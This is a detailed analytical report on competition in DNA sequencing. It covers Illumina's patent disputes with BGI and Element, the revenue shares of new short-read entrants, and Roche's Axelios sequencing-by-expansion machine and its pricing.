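BGI also had patents, and one of its lawsuits cost Illumina far more than BGI ever had to pay. In May 2019 BGI's American unit, Complete Genomics, sued Illumina in Delaware over "two-channel" sequencing, which identifies the four DNA bases using two colours instead of four. One base shows the first colour, another the second, a third shows both, and the fourth stays dark. The machine then needs fewer images per cycle, which makes it faster and cheaper to build. Several of Illumina's main products worked this way.

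On 6 May 2022 the jury found that Illumina had wilfully infringed two Complete Genomics patents and awarded Complete Genomics $333.8 million. Because the infringement was wilful, the judge could have raised the award to as much as $1 billion. Illumina had countersued over three of its own patents. The jury found that Complete Genomics had infringed two of them, but it also found every claim Illumina had asserted invalid, so Complete Genomics owed nothing.

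The two companies' verdicts differed so much in size because Illumina sold far more machines. A patent that covers the market leader's products earns large damages even if its owner sells almost nothing. Yet the smaller award came with a ban that shut BGI out of the US market, while the larger one left Illumina free to keep selling. K&L Gates reports that Complete Genomics had asked for damages and a 5.5% royalty on the products until the patents expired in 2029. The royalty would have cost Illumina $55 million for each $1 billion of sales it covered. An incumbent that loses a patent case can often pay and keep selling, as Illumina did, but an entrant under an injunction has no sales to pay from.

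The companies settled on 14 July 2022, two months after the verdict. Illumina agreed to pay $325 million, and both sides agreed to drop their challenges to the two judgments. MGI described the payment as a net figure that reflected the damages each side had won. This is consistent with the difference between the two awards, $333.8 million and $8 million, which is $325.8 million. The licences and the truce therefore seem to have involved no further cash.

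Illumina received a fully paid licence to the two-channel patents, which removed the risk of paying royalties until 2029. BioCentury's *July 14 Quick Takes* (2022) reports that BGI received a similar licence to three Illumina patents on "image mix" technology. The companies also dropped their antitrust claims and agreed not to bring US patent or antitrust suits against each other, or against each other's customers, until 1 October 2025. No liability would build up for existing machines during that period. The agreement not to sue excluded patents on prenatal testing and Grail's patents on early cancer detection, both clinical uses with valuable sales.

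The patents and the court set the dates on which BGI could start selling, and the settlement did not bring them forward. Its main benefit to BGI was that for three years American customers could buy BGI's machines without fear that an Illumina patent suit would stop their supply. Since October 2025 either company has been free to sue again. Illumina (2026) describes no new case with BGI in its report for the quarter to June 2026, but it does not describe its cases with Element either, so the omission is only weak evidence that there is no new case.

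### Illumina and Element

Three former Illumina employees helped found Element in San Diego in 2017, and the company launched its first sequencer in March 2022. Illumina sued Element in Delaware on 15 May 2025 over five patents (listed in ip fray 2025) that cover the machine rather than the chemistry. Four share the title "Systems, methods, and apparatuses to image a sample for biological or chemical analysis", and the fifth covers a flow cell cartridge with a floating seal bracket. The imaging patents go back to applications filed in 2011, so they should last until about 2031.

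Element Biosciences called the claims meritless and argued that the technology in the patents "well predates Illumina". If Element can prove this with earlier machines or publications, the patents are invalid. There appears to have been no verdict by December 2026.

Element responded with three lawsuits in September 2025. Two, filed in Delaware and Munich, were over patents it had licensed from others. Element Biosciences (2025) said most of Illumina's current range infringed them, from the small MiSeq to the NovaSeq X, its largest machine. In the third, an antitrust suit in California, Element accused Illumina of maintaining its monopoly illegally.

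The antitrust suit has gone badly for Element so far. Element alleged that Illumina had threatened to raise the price of consumables to push customers into buying its new machines, given discounts to customers who agreed to buy only from Illumina, and told customers that Element might not survive. It also alleged that discounts of more than 50% had taken some prices below cost. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 28 May 2026. A&O Shearman's *Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims in NGS Instrument Case* (2026) explains that Element had identified no contract term that tied customers to Illumina, and that one customer had refused an exclusive deal. Element had also offered no facts about Illumina's costs, so the judge could not infer that its prices were below cost.

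The judge ruled on Element's complaint as written, without deciding whether the events took place, and she let Element amend it. In July Element described its antitrust claims as still pending.

Element's patent suits have gone better. In Delaware, Illumina asked the court to throw out one of Element's four patents, arguing that it covered mathematical procedures, which are not patentable by themselves. The magistrate judge advised against this in the US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Report and Recommendation* (2026), criticising the "lackluster analysis presented by both sides" and leaving Illumina free to raise the point later. The trial judge adopted her advice on 17 June, so the case continues. Element has since added a fifth patent.

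On 14 July 2026 Element Biosciences (2026) announced that the Munich court had ruled in its favor, finding that Illumina infringed a German patent on an imaging method. The judgment bans Illumina from supplying infringing machines and consumables in Germany. It also orders the company to pay damages and recall products supplied to commercial customers since 31 March 2023. The judgment names the MiSeq and its clinical version, but it also covers any other Illumina machine that takes images in the way the court described. How much it hurts Illumina depends on whether that includes the larger machines. Illumina can appeal, but Element can enforce the judgment in the meantime once it deposits a security. The patent's number indicates a 2008 filing, so any ban should end in 2028.

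Illumina had meanwhile also sued Element and a Portuguese distributor in the Lisbon division of the Unified Patent Court on 10 December 2025, according to GreyB's *Illumina vs. Element Biosciences*. The court opened in 2023, and one of its rulings can apply in 18 EU countries, whereas Illumina had needed a separate case against BGI in each country. The patent again covers hardware, including a deck that holds the fluid-carrying part of the machine. Element asked the court to dismiss the case because Illumina had left the words "that supports a fluidic device" out of its summary of the main claim. On 1 April the Unified Patent Court (2026) called this an obvious clerical mistake and let Illumina correct it.

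Element has asked the Unified Patent Court's judges in Lisbon to revoke the patent, which could end it in every country where the court's ruling applies. The court has set a hearing on both infringement and revocation for 17 December 2026.

Patent owners other than Illumina can also sue entrants. Harvard and 10x Genomics sued Element in May 2026 over four patents on detecting molecules inside cells and tissue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Harvard, 10x Patent Suit Targets Newer Cell-Mapping Platform* (2026). The suit concerns a newer Element product that both maps cells and sequences DNA.

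### How far later patents replace the old ones

At the end of 2025 Illumina owned or exclusively licensed 1,380 US patents, which expire between 2026 and 2050, with another 1,120 applications pending. The number of patents hardly changed when five of them ended. It is a poor guide to how well Illumina can exclude rivals, because it includes patents on microarrays, software and laboratory methods that a competing sequencer may not need.

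How much a patent hinders a rival depends on whether the rival can do without the patented part. BGI could not easily do without the cap, and it sold no sequencers in the United States while the ban lasted. The parts at issue in the Element cases look easier to change. An engineer can redesign a seal bracket or rearrange a sample deck, although the new version needs testing and machines already in laboratories keep the old design. A ban on the cartridges would be more serious for Element, because its customers could not run their machines without them.

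Illumina also patents improvements to the chemistry. It calls its current version, XLEAP-SBS, its fastest and most robust. Patents on an improvement do not stop rivals from using the original azidomethyl cap, but they can leave those rivals with worse results. Suppose the off-patent chemistry keeps 99.8% of strands in step per cycle and the improved version keeps 99.9%. The share of strands in step falls to 74% after 150 cycles with the off-patent version and after 300 with the improved one, so the improved version can read DNA twice as long at the same quality. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a rival's product may not be competitive even after an old patent ends. A patent on one enzyme doesn't cover every enzyme, so a rival can still look for its own way to reach 99.9%.

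The court cases so far suggest that the newer patents are weaker. Illumina obtained an injunction against BGI about a year after it first sued in California. It sued Element more than three years after Element's first launch, and no court appears to have stopped Element's sales in the year and a half since. The comparison is limited because Illumina may not have asked for an early injunction against Element, and the Delaware and Lisbon judges have yet to rule on its main claims.

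Even a failed lawsuit can help an incumbent, because it costs the smaller company money and may worry its customers. Illumina named legal expenses among the main reasons its operating expenses rose by $37 million in the first half of 2026. Its revenue in those six months was $2.25 billion, so it can afford long disputes better than a startup can. There is no public measure of how many laboratories have avoided Element because of the lawsuits.

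A small change in Illumina's market share after 2022 is weak evidence that patents never mattered, because most of its competitors had not been under a ban. The court orders kept only BGI out of the United States, and similar orders applied to it in parts of Europe. Element launched in the United States five months before the first of the BGI dates, and companies with quite different methods, such as Oxford Nanopore, were already selling there. For these competitors, the end of the cap patents removed at most a constraint on how they could design their chemistry.

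## The rivals that entered around the patent expiry, and what they won

Four new short-read sequencers came to market in the United States between 2022 and 2024: Element's AVITI, Singular Genomics' G4, PacBio's Onso and Ultima Genomics' UG 100. A scientist at the drug company AstraZeneca, quoted in the trade magazine GEN, called 2022 the best year for sequencing since 2006. By 2025 the new short-read makers together had just under 3% of sequencing revenue.

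### The four machines

Element's founders started the company in 2017 to improve each part of a sequencer separately. Its chemistry splits Illumina's main step in two. To read a base, the AVITI adds large dye-carrying molecules that each hold several copies of one base. Each molecule binds several strands of a cluster at once, so it stays in place long enough to be photographed and the machine can use less of it. The machine then washes these molecules away and extends each strand by one capped base that has no dye.

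Element's AVITI cost $289,000 when it launched in March 2022. That September, Element offered three human genomes for $1,680, or $560 each, slightly less than the $600 that Illumina gave as the going rate. The genomics consultant Shawn Baker reported in SanDiegOmics' *2022 Sequencing Market Share* that Element had shipped four machines by June 2022 and had 50 orders a year later. Element raised more than $550 million in two funding rounds, in 2021 and 2024. In 2026 it was still independent and in litigation with Illumina, and it was preparing a larger machine, the VITARI.

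Singular was founded in 2016. It raised more than $220 million by going public in 2021 and launched the G4 at the end of that year for about $320,000. The G4's chemistry is the closest of the four to Illumina's, using a labelled, capped base and taking a photograph in every cycle. Singular promoted the machine for its speed. The longest run took around 19 hours, about half the time some competing machines needed, and a laboratory could run the G4's four flow cells independently.

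Singular sold five machines in 2022 and had revenue of $760,000. That is $152,000 per machine, less than half the list price, which suggests heavy discounts or payments due in later years. In 2025 the investment firm Deerfield took the company private at about 3% of its 2021 share sale price, adjusted for a share consolidation. By early 2026 Singular had largely moved away from the market it set out to win. SanDiegOmics described it then as back from a pause with a "spatial" sequencer, which reads molecules in place in a slice of tissue.

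Ultima, also founded in 2016, raised about $600 million before showing its machine, the UG 100, in June 2022. The machine adds one type of uncapped base at a time, with a few of the bases labelled, and the brightness indicates how many identical bases a strand has taken up. It therefore has the same difficulty with repeated bases as 454 and Ion Torrent. It saves money by spreading the DNA on a spinning silicon wafer instead of a flow cell. Lior Pachter's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology criticised some of the early data, and Ultima gave no clear price for the machine. General sales began in early 2024, so by the definition of entry used here, Ultima arrived about two years after Element. It now advertises a genome for $80.

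PacBio, the long-read company that Illumina had tried to buy, got the chemistry for its short-read sequencer, the Onso, by acquiring the startup Omniome in 2021 for about $600 million, with a further $200 million depending on progress. In this method a labelled base binds to the next position without joining the strand. The machine photographs it, washes it off and attaches a base in a separate step. The reads are very accurate, and PacBio argued that this saves money because a laboratory needs fewer of them. It announced the Onso in October 2022 at about $259,000 and began shipping it in 2023. Charlie Johnson, who runs a genomics centre at Texas A&M, admired the machine's performance but wondered why PacBio would want to compete with Illumina in short reads. PacBio was cutting back by 2024, and Baker's review of the competition in early 2026 did not include the Onso.

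### Did the end of the patents bring them in?

Despite the timing, most of the evidence counts against a connection between the patents' expiry and the new machines. All four technologies were in development at least five years before the first US cap patent ended in August 2022. Element began selling five months before the patent ended, and Ultima's method has no cap that the patents could cover. The companies also used their own chemistry, which they would hardly have needed if they had been waiting to copy Illumina's.

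Founding dates alone don't show whether these rivals timed their entry to the patent expiry. Expiry dates are public, so a company that planned to sell when the patents ended would have been founded years earlier. At Illumina's average of more than eight years to bring a new sequencing technology to market, a developer aiming for 2022 would have had to start by about 2014. Singular, Element and PacBio also use capped bases of some kind, and the approaching expiry may have made their investors less afraid of a lawsuit over them, though no published evidence shows that it did.

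The availability of funding explains the timing of the rivals' entry better than the patent expiry does. Element and Singular raised large sums in 2021, and Omniome's owners sold the company that year, when investors were paying unusually high prices for biotechnology companies. Many developers were also already at work by 2019, when Illumina and PacBio listed 24 companies for the CMA. MGI is the clearest case of a rival whose entry depended on the patents.

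### Cheaper genomes

Illumina's NovaSeq X, announced in September 2022, cost about $1 million. Axios reported that it would sequence a human genome for less than $240. GEN gave the target as $2 per gigabase (a billion bases), 59% less than on the NovaSeq 6000, previously Illumina's largest machine. A genome takes about 100 gigabases, allowing for some waste, so the target comes to $200 per genome, which is now Illumina's list price. Ultima undercut this with a $100 genome and later an $80 one. In February 2026 Element announced the VITARI, a desktop machine that it said would also reach $100, which SanDiegOmics noted would be half Illumina's price.

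These prices mostly exclude the cost of the machine. A $1 million NovaSeq X can sequence about 20,000 genomes a year, so over five years at full use it adds $10 to the cost of each genome. At a tenth of that workload it adds $100. A smaller machine can therefore cost less overall for a laboratory that sequences few genomes, even if its chemicals cost somewhat more, while a large centre gains little from a lower purchase price.

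Illumina can't have designed the NovaSeq X in response to Element's launch six months earlier. Johnson told GEN that the new chemistry had a different enzyme, caps, linkers and dyes, and such a redesign takes years. Illumina had talked about the chemistry in January 2022, before Element or Ultima had shown a machine. Catharine Aquino, who manages genomic analysis at the Functional Genomics Center Zurich, credited Illumina with innovating more than its dominance required.

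Competition more plausibly influenced when Illumina announced the machine and how low it set the price. The $2 price depended on a flow cell that would not arrive until the second half of 2023, and the new chemistry would not reach the NextSeq, Illumina's mid-sized machine, until 2024. An early announcement gives customers a reason to wait instead of buying from a rival. But as Baker observed at the time, it also gave them over a year to ask why they should buy a NextSeq with "future promises" when Element's machine was cheaper and available. A price response is likely, given the early announcement, Jay Shendure's view that the launch was a response to competition, and the four years up to 2019 in which the cost of a genome barely changed. This evidence doesn't show how much of the 59% came from competition.

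The reductions did not reach every customer at once. The largest were on the biggest machines, where Ultima was the challenger. The AVITI, G4 and Onso competed mainly with the NextSeq.

Illumina's customers are getting much more data for their money. In its *ILMN Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Illumina reported that the data output of its connected large and mid-sized machines had grown more than 30% in a year, while its revenue from sequencing consumables had grown 5%. If the two figures cover roughly the same machines, revenue per gigabase fell by about 19% (1.05 / 1.30 = 0.81). The NovaSeq X accounted for 83% of volume but only 59% of revenue, so a gigabase on it brought in about 30% as much as one on the older machines. Most of this saving went to laboratories that had stayed with Illumina.

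### How much of the market they won

The best public estimates of market share are Baker's. They cover revenue from sequencing machines and the reagents (chemicals) they use, because revenue is much easier to estimate than the amount of DNA data produced. For 2022 and 2023, Baker started from each company's reported revenue and subtracted revenue from other sources, such as Illumina's services and microarrays. The revenues below come from SanDiegOmics' *2023 Sequencing Market Share*, and the shares and the HHI are calculated from them.

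| Company | 2022 revenue ($ million) | 2022 share | 2023 revenue ($ million) | 2023 share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illumina | 3,564 | 80.5% | 3,493 | 76.6% |
| Ion Torrent | 300 | 6.8% | 300 | 6.6% |
| BGI (MGI) | 255 | 5.8% | 322 | 7.1% |
| Oxford Nanopore | 178 | 4.0% | 216 | 4.7% |
| PacBio | 128 | 2.9% | 201 | 4.4% |
| Element | 4.19 | 0.1% | 25 | 0.5% |
| Singular | 0.76 | 0.0% | 3 | 0.1% |
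| **HHI** | | **6,576** | | **6,003** |

Baker printed Illumina's 2023 share as 77.6%, but the share calculated from the revenues is 76.6%, and the printed shares add up to 101%. This error understates Illumina's loss of share by about a point. Ultima is missing because it had not yet begun general sales, and PacBio's total includes any revenue from the Onso.

The HHI fell by 573 points in a year, a large change for this index, almost entirely because Illumina's share fell. Element's growth from 0.1% to 0.5% added less than one point. The index was still far above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Illumina's share would have to drop below about 42% before the index could reach that level, even if many small rivals split the rest.

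The combined revenue of Illumina's rivals rose by about $201 million in 2023. PacBio gained $73 million of that, BGI $67 million and Oxford Nanopore $38 million, while Element and Singular gained $23 million between them. The first three had been selling sequencers for years, and they won nearly nine tenths of the increase, at least among the companies Baker counted.

Some of these revenue figures are guesses. Thermo Fisher does not report Ion Torrent's sequencing revenue separately, and Baker calls the $300 million figure "a total guess". If the true figure were $150 million in both years, Illumina's share would have been 83.3% in 2022 and 79.2% in 2023; if it were $450 million, the shares would have been 77.8% and 74.2%. The guess changes the level of Illumina's share, but the fall is about four points either way. Element's 2022 revenue is also a guess, based on perhaps 15 machines shipped,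 but it is too small to affect the result.

Baker's later series shows Illumina's share falling from 83.8% in 2021 to 77.4% in 2025. It adds Illumina's sequencing services and counts all of Oxford Nanopore's revenue, so its figures cannot be combined with the earlier ones to show a single trend. For example, if Illumina had earned $400 million from sequencing services in 2023, counting that revenue would have raised its share that year from 76.6% to 78.5%.

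In the later series, Illumina lost 6.4 percentage points in four years. The new short-read makers went from zero to just under 3%, less than half of what Illumina lost. Long-read makers gained a similar amount, rising from 6.2% to 8.9%, although Illumina's cap patents had never kept them off the market. MGI gained perhaps one point.

Baker puts the whole market at around $5 billion a year, roughly flat since 2021, so a share of just under 3% is worth a little less than $150 million a year. Element, Singular and Ultima had together raised at least $1.3 billion to compete in that market.

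Revenue share probably understates how much sequencing customers now do on the new machines, because sequencing on them costs less. If the newcomers' 3% of revenue had all come from Ultima genomes at $80 each, and Illumina's 77.4% from genomes at $200 each, Ultima would have sequenced about one genome for every ten of Illumina's, with one twenty-sixth of the revenue. This is only an illustration, because real revenue also includes machines and many other kinds of work. Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of output shares for these years.

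### Why so few customers moved

Aquino's centre in Zurich shows how a rival can win a sale without winning much of the market. In 2022 the centre ran two of Illumina's NovaSeqs. Aquino said she would consider a UG 100 but worried about Ultima's vague specifications and the lack of data from customers. In 2023 the centre made its largest purchase, a NovaSeq X from Illumina, which took so much of the budget that it could not afford PacBio's new long-read machine as well. By early 2024 it also had an AVITI from Element and might soon get a G4, according to GEN (2024).

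Aquino said newcomers struggle because most people who do sequencing already own Illumina machines, so a new company has to "provide a big added value". The new short-read machines were somewhat cheaper or faster than the ones customers already had but, at least at first, did not allow new kinds of research. Element and Singular later added the ability to study cells and tissue, which gives a laboratory a reason to buy a second machine even if it keeps the first.

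Buyers also held back for fear that a supplier might fail. A sequencer is useless without its maker's chemicals, and Alex Dickinson, a former Illumina executive, told GEN that every new company might go out of business because it was spending so fast. Dickinson might be expected to favour Illumina, but GEN described him as often sceptical of it. He and Johnson both predicted in early 2024 that some of the newcomers would not last the year. They were partly right. Singular agreed that December to sell itself for a small fraction of its former value, but Element and Ultima survived.

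That fear helps the incumbent whether or not it is justified. Customers hold back, so the entrant earns less and has to raise more money, which makes it look even riskier. Illumina spent $492 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Illumina (2026), and funded it from profitable sales. At that rate, it would take about 16 months to spend what the three startups had raised by the count above, though some of its research concerns products other than sequencers.

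The technical work of switching seems to have been a smaller obstacle, at least in research. Laboratories usually attach Illumina's adapters when they prepare DNA or RNA, so they have to convert these samples before another company's machine can read them. Aquino and colleagues compared RNA results from the NovaSeq 6000, NovaSeq X, AVITI and G4. Conversion produced more duplicate reads, but the overall results did not change significantly. This makes conversion a poor explanation for Illumina's hold on research customers, although one comparison of one type of sample can't show that conversion is harmless everywhere.

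Even Illumina's own customers were slow to move to a cheaper Illumina machine. More than three years after the NovaSeq X launched, about 17% of volume was still on older models. In the second quarter of 2026, Illumina placed over ten new units of the older NovaSeq 6000 because some customers planned to stay on it for years. A rival would face the same reluctance, and its customers would also have to learn to work with a new supplier and worry about whether it would survive.

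Timing also helped Illumina. Baker had suggested in late 2022 that customers might switch to the UG 100 if it arrived before Illumina's new products, but Illumina began shipping the NovaSeq X first, in 2023. By the time Ultima opened general sales a year later, many of the largest laboratories had just committed $1 million or more to Illumina again.

The growth in demand also came from the customers who find it hardest to switch. Clinical laboratories provided about 65% of Illumina's sequencing consumables revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Their purchases grew 15% from a year earlier outside China, while those of research and other non-clinical customers fell 7%. Newcomers usually start with researchers, who do not have to revalidate a medical test when they switch. Illumina attributed the 7% decline to uncertain research funding. Some of it could be business lost to Element, Ultima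 or the long-read companies, but Illumina's figures do not separate the two causes.

### Illumina's results since 2025

Illumina's revenue hardly grew in 2025. It was flat in the third quarter at $1.08 billion and began growing again only in the fourth. The 2026 forecast the company issued in February implies revenue of about $4.3 billion for all of 2025.

Illumina's revenue rose 4.8% to $1.09 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 9.5% to $1.16 billion in the second. About two percentage points of the second-quarter growth came from acquisitions. Illumina placed more than 95 NovaSeq X machines that quarter, nearly twice the number of orders Element had received for its much cheaper AVITI by June 2023. In the third quarter, revenue rose 4.2% to $1.13 billion, according to StockStory's *Illumina (NASDAQ:ILMN) reports sales below analyst estimates in Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). Profit that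 quarter was $220 million.

The price cuts have not visibly damaged Illumina's profitability. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 66.2% in the first half of 2026, up from 65.6% a year earlier. But cheaper sequencing has probably held back its growth. StockStory calculates that revenue rose by only 1.2% a year over the past five years. By late October 2026, $1,000 invested in Illumina five years earlier was worth about $564, even though the company had kept most of its market share.

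On 30 October 2026, the day after the third-quarter results, Illumina's shares had fallen 17.7% by the afternoon, removing roughly $7.7 billion from its market value. StockStory's *Why Illumina (ILMN) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026) linked the fall to revenue below analysts' expectations and to Illumina's place on a Chinese government list of "unreliable entities". The revenue shortfall was largely an accounting effect of US tariff refunds, which reduced reported revenue from $1,166 million to $1,129 million, against an expected $1,150 million. The refunds also raised profit, so the quarter's margins somewhat overstate the company's underlying profitability.

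The German investment journalist Doepke (2026), in *Illumina-Aktie bricht massiv ein*, instead blamed the shares' high valuation. They had more than doubled since January and were still up 75% for the year after the fall. Explanations of a single day's trading are always partly guesswork, and both of these may be right. Competition from other sequencing companies is not part of either. Along with the results, Illumina raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $4.64 billion and $4.66 billion, about 7% more than its 2025 revenue.

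## Roche's entry with a different sequencing method

Roche launched a new DNA sequencer, the Axelios 1, on 29 June 2026, nearly four years after the first of Illumina's cap patents ended in the United States. The machine does not use capped bases, so Roche did not need to wait for those patents to end. Roche is the first company much larger than Illumina to enter the market since the first patent ended. Roche's sales in the first half of 2026 were 30.4 billion Swiss francs (Roche, 2026), while Illumina's revenue in the same period was $2.25 billion.

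### How sequencing by expansion works

A nanopore is a tiny hole in a membrane. As a strand of DNA passes through it, the bases change an electrical signal in ways that reveal their order. Oxford Nanopore's machines read DNA this way. But the bases are small, similar and close together, so their signals overlap. Most developers tried to measure the signals better, according to Switzerland Omics (2026). Sequencing by expansion instead copies the DNA into a longer molecule that is easier to read.

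The Axelios consists of two instruments, and the first makes the copy. It uses four artificial building blocks, one for each base. Each block contains a reporter, a section that gives a distinctive signal. An enzyme moves along the DNA and joins the matching blocks in order. Natural enzymes handle such large building blocks poorly, so the developers engineered their own. According to Roche's *Sequencing by expansion (SBX) technology*, additives steady the growing molecule so that the enzyme can copy longer stretches. Acid then breaks a bond in each block, which lets the molecule stretch to about 50 times the length of the original DNA. Roche calls the result an Xpandomer.

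The second instrument reads the Xpandomers on a chip with about 8 million wells, each covered by a membrane with a single nanopore. Each voltage pulse moves the Xpandomer forward by one reporter, and the chip measures the change in resistance. According to Roche's *Nanopore technology*, the instrument can clean out the membranes and pores after a run and form them again, so a laboratory can reuse the chip.

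Illumina's machines read billions of clusters at once but add only one base per cycle. The 44-hour run described in the Grail case had 300 cycles, or about one every nine minutes. The Axelios reads far fewer molecules at a time but reads each one much faster. Roche's *AXELIOS 1 Platform* gives an output of at least 1.8 trillion bases in four hours, counting each base once although the machine reads it on both strands of the DNA. Counting both strands, each well reads an average of about 31 bases per second.

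Reading both strands, which Roche calls duplex sequencing, is more accurate than simplex sequencing, which reads one strand but yields more data for the same money. A single reading gets up to 0.7% of bases wrong, or about 1 in 140. Counting only the bases on which the two strands agree lowers the error rate to about 1 in 6,300. These figures are Roche's own, and *Deciphering transcriptome complexity via long‐read sequencing*, a 2026 review, warns that many performance figures for new sequencers still come mainly from their manufacturers.

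The Axelios can read pieces of up to about 1,500 bases, but its duplex reads average about 250, so it competes more directly with Illumina than with the long-read companies. In a demonstration with the Broad Institute and Boston Children's Hospital, it produced whole-genome results in under four hours, according to Mendelspod's *Inventor Mark Kokoris on Roche’s New Sequencing by Expansion*. Routine duplex sequencing takes more than 18 hours: about nine to prepare the DNA, another four to make the Xpandomers, and up to five and a half for a full sequencing run.

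### How Roche acquired the technology

Mark Kokoris, Allan Stephan and Bob McRuer founded Stratos Genomics in Seattle in 2007 to develop the chemistry. *The evolution of nanopore sequencing*, a scholarly review, reports that Stratos could read 210 bases by 2013. The company raised only about $60 million before Roche bought it, according to Horsman's *How a Dark Horse Candidate is Upending the Sequencing Market* (2025). Horsman, now a biotechnology investor, worked for Stratos and then Roche from 2018 to 2022 and admires the technology.

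Roche became involved in 2014, the year after it announced the closure of 454. It agreed to invest up to $15 million in Stratos and a month later bought Genia Technologies, a Californian company developing a nanopore chip. Roche paid $125 million in cash and promised up to $225 million more, according to BioSpace's *Roche Guns For DNA Sequencing Technology In $350 Million Buyout Deal* (2014). Genia had planned to use its own chemistry and a disposable chip. Instrument Business Outlook's *Roche Acquires Nanopore-Sequencing Firm* (2014) notes that Roche also had an agreement with PacBio, which was developing diagnostic sequencing products for it. Roche was backing several approaches at once, and the combination it eventually sold differed from the one it had bought Genia for.

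Roche announced in May 2020 that it had acquired Stratos for an undisclosed price (Roche, 2020). It unveiled the technology in February 2025, when Kokoris and colleagues published the chemistry in *Sequencing by Expansion (SBX)* (2025). Roche launched it 16 months later, 19 years after Stratos was founded, 12 years after buying Genia and six years after buying Stratos.

This history supports Illumina's claim to the CMA that a new sequencing technology takes more than eight years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The $60 million that Stratos raised and the initial payment for Genia come to $185 million before Roche's own development costs. The history also shows why patents alone are a poor guide to when an incumbent will face a serious rival. Illumina's cap patents did not block this method, but making it work took nearly as long as a patent's 20-year term.

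### Prices and output

Roche announced the machine's price in October 2025, according to *Guggenheim maintains Illumina stock Buy rating following Roche’s AXELIOS pricing* (2025). It announced the price of a run in February 2026 at a conference, according to *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) on the genomics blog Omics! Omics! Satija and Kaesebier of Reuters reported the company's sales targets at the launch. Outside Roche, the investment firm Guggenheim supplied the comparison with Illumina used below, and Nava Whiteford, who writes a newsletter on sequencing, calculated the simplex price.

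| Measure | Figure | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the Axelios 1 | $750,000 | Roche |
| Price of Illumina's high-throughput machines | About $1 million | Guggenheim |
| Price of a four-hour run | $2,400 | Roche |
| Human genomes per run, duplex | About 16 | Roche |
| Run cost per genome, duplex | $150 | Roche |
| Run cost per genome, simplex | $30 | Whiteford |
| Machines planned for the first year | About 100 | Roche |
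| Long-term goal for annual sales | Over 1 billion Swiss francs ($1.1 billion) | Roche |

Roche's price of $150 per genome is below Illumina's list price of $200 but above Ultima's $80 and the $100 that Element has promised. Omics! Omics! reported that many people, including some nervous competitors, did not see the price as decisive. According to the blog, a new Illumina flow cell might bring Illumina's cost down to around $150. The new flow cell could be a price response to Roche, but the blog noted that many laboratories already got similar output from the existing one.

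The Axelios's lower price makes little difference to a large centre. At four runs per working day, an Axelios can sequence about 16,000 genomes a year, so its price adds about $9 per genome over five years, almost the same as for a NovaSeq X at full use. A laboratory that sequences 2,000 genomes a year would save more per genome, paying $75 for the machine instead of $100.

Very small laboratories may not get the advertised run price. That price assumes 20 uses of each chip, and Roche's *Be 1 step ahead with AXELIOS 1* requires the laboratory to complete them within 90 days of the first use. That amounts to 320 genomes in 90 days, or about 1,300 a year. As of March, Roche had not said what a chip costs or who would pay if one failed early. Such failures were rare in the company's own data.

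Roche has room to cut its prices later. For customers who can accept the lower accuracy of simplex sequencing, the cost per genome is already far below any competitor's. Roche also expects to make the chips denser and move Xpandomers through the pores faster, which would spread the cost of a run over more data. Omics! Omics! suggested that Roche might compete harder on price once it had supplied its first customers.

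### A serious threat, but a slow one

Tycho Peterson, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called the Axelios the "greatest credible competitive threat in years", MedTech Dive reported. Roche's size supports his view. It spent 11.7 billion Swiss francs on research and development in 2019, more than ten times what Illumina now spends in a year, though most of that went to medicines. It also has a worldwide sales force that already sells to diagnostic laboratories, which none of the startups had.

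Buyers feared that Element, Singular and Ultima would collapse. Roche is in no danger of running out of money, but buyers have to consider whether it will stay committed to sequencing. Horsman writes that Roche has had a "checkered reputation" among academic sequencing laboratories since it discontinued its 454 sequencers in 2016.

Satija and Kaesebier report that other analysts expected Roche to push gradually for market share, and Roche's plan fits that view. Illumina placed over 100 NovaSeq X machines in the last quarter of 2025 and had about 890 in use, according to MarketBeat's *Illumina Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. If Illumina keeps placing about 95 a quarter, it will have about 1,460 by mid-2027. Roche's 100 would then make up about 6% of the combined total.

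At list price, 100 machines would bring in $75 million, or 1.5% of a $5 billion market. That is about half of what all the new short-read makers together earned in 2025, and Roche would earn more from chemicals. Whiteford (2026), in *Roche Axelios Launch*, thought that 100 machines were feasible and that they would not bring Roche meaningful revenue but might hurt Illumina.

The long-term goal of $1.1 billion in annual sales is much more ambitious. That would be over a fifth of today's market by Baker's estimate. A machine that does one run every working day uses about $600,000 of chemicals a year, so Roche would need around 1,800 machines to reach the goal from chemicals alone. With four runs a day, it would need about 460, which is still more than four times the first-year plan.

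Academic laboratories that sequence samples for other researchers, known as core laboratories, may be slow to adopt Roche's Axelios machine. *Who's Going to Buy Roche Axelios?* (2026), a post on the blog Omics! Omics!, draws on conversations with a few of their directors and online comments from others, and concludes that very few were in a hurry to try it. US federal funding was unpredictable, and some laboratories did not need so much capacity. Companies that sequence for paying clients faced a different obstacle, because many clients specifically wanted Illumina data. The post calls its survey "completely unscientific", but the findings match the reluctance that Element and Ultima had already met.

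Some of Roche's gains may also come from companies other than Illumina. Horsman thought the technology was an even bigger threat to Ion Torrent than to Illumina, because Ion Torrent's customers are largely clinical. Sales won from Ion Torrent would make Roche a substantial competitor without reducing Illumina's share.

### Research use and clinical tests

For now, Roche sells the Axelios only for research, not diagnosis, and describes clinical applications as a future possibility (Roche, 2026). This keeps the machine out of clinical laboratories, the main source of Illumina's recent growth. Over 60% of the NovaSeq X machines Illumina placed in the last quarter of 2025 went to clinical customers. In June 2026, analysts at J.P. Morgan called this customer base "sticky" and reported that laboratories already moving to the NovaSeq X were not urgently planning to switch again.

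The first clinical comparisons are encouraging. Edwin Cuppen, who works with Roche in Amsterdam, tested cancer samples and found that the Axelios and Illumina's machines agreed on a wide range of measures, such as whether a tumour had lost the ability to repair certain errors in its DNA. These measures summarise each tumour, so they do not show whether the machines detected the same individual mutations. A company moving an existing test to the Axelios would still have to revalidate it.

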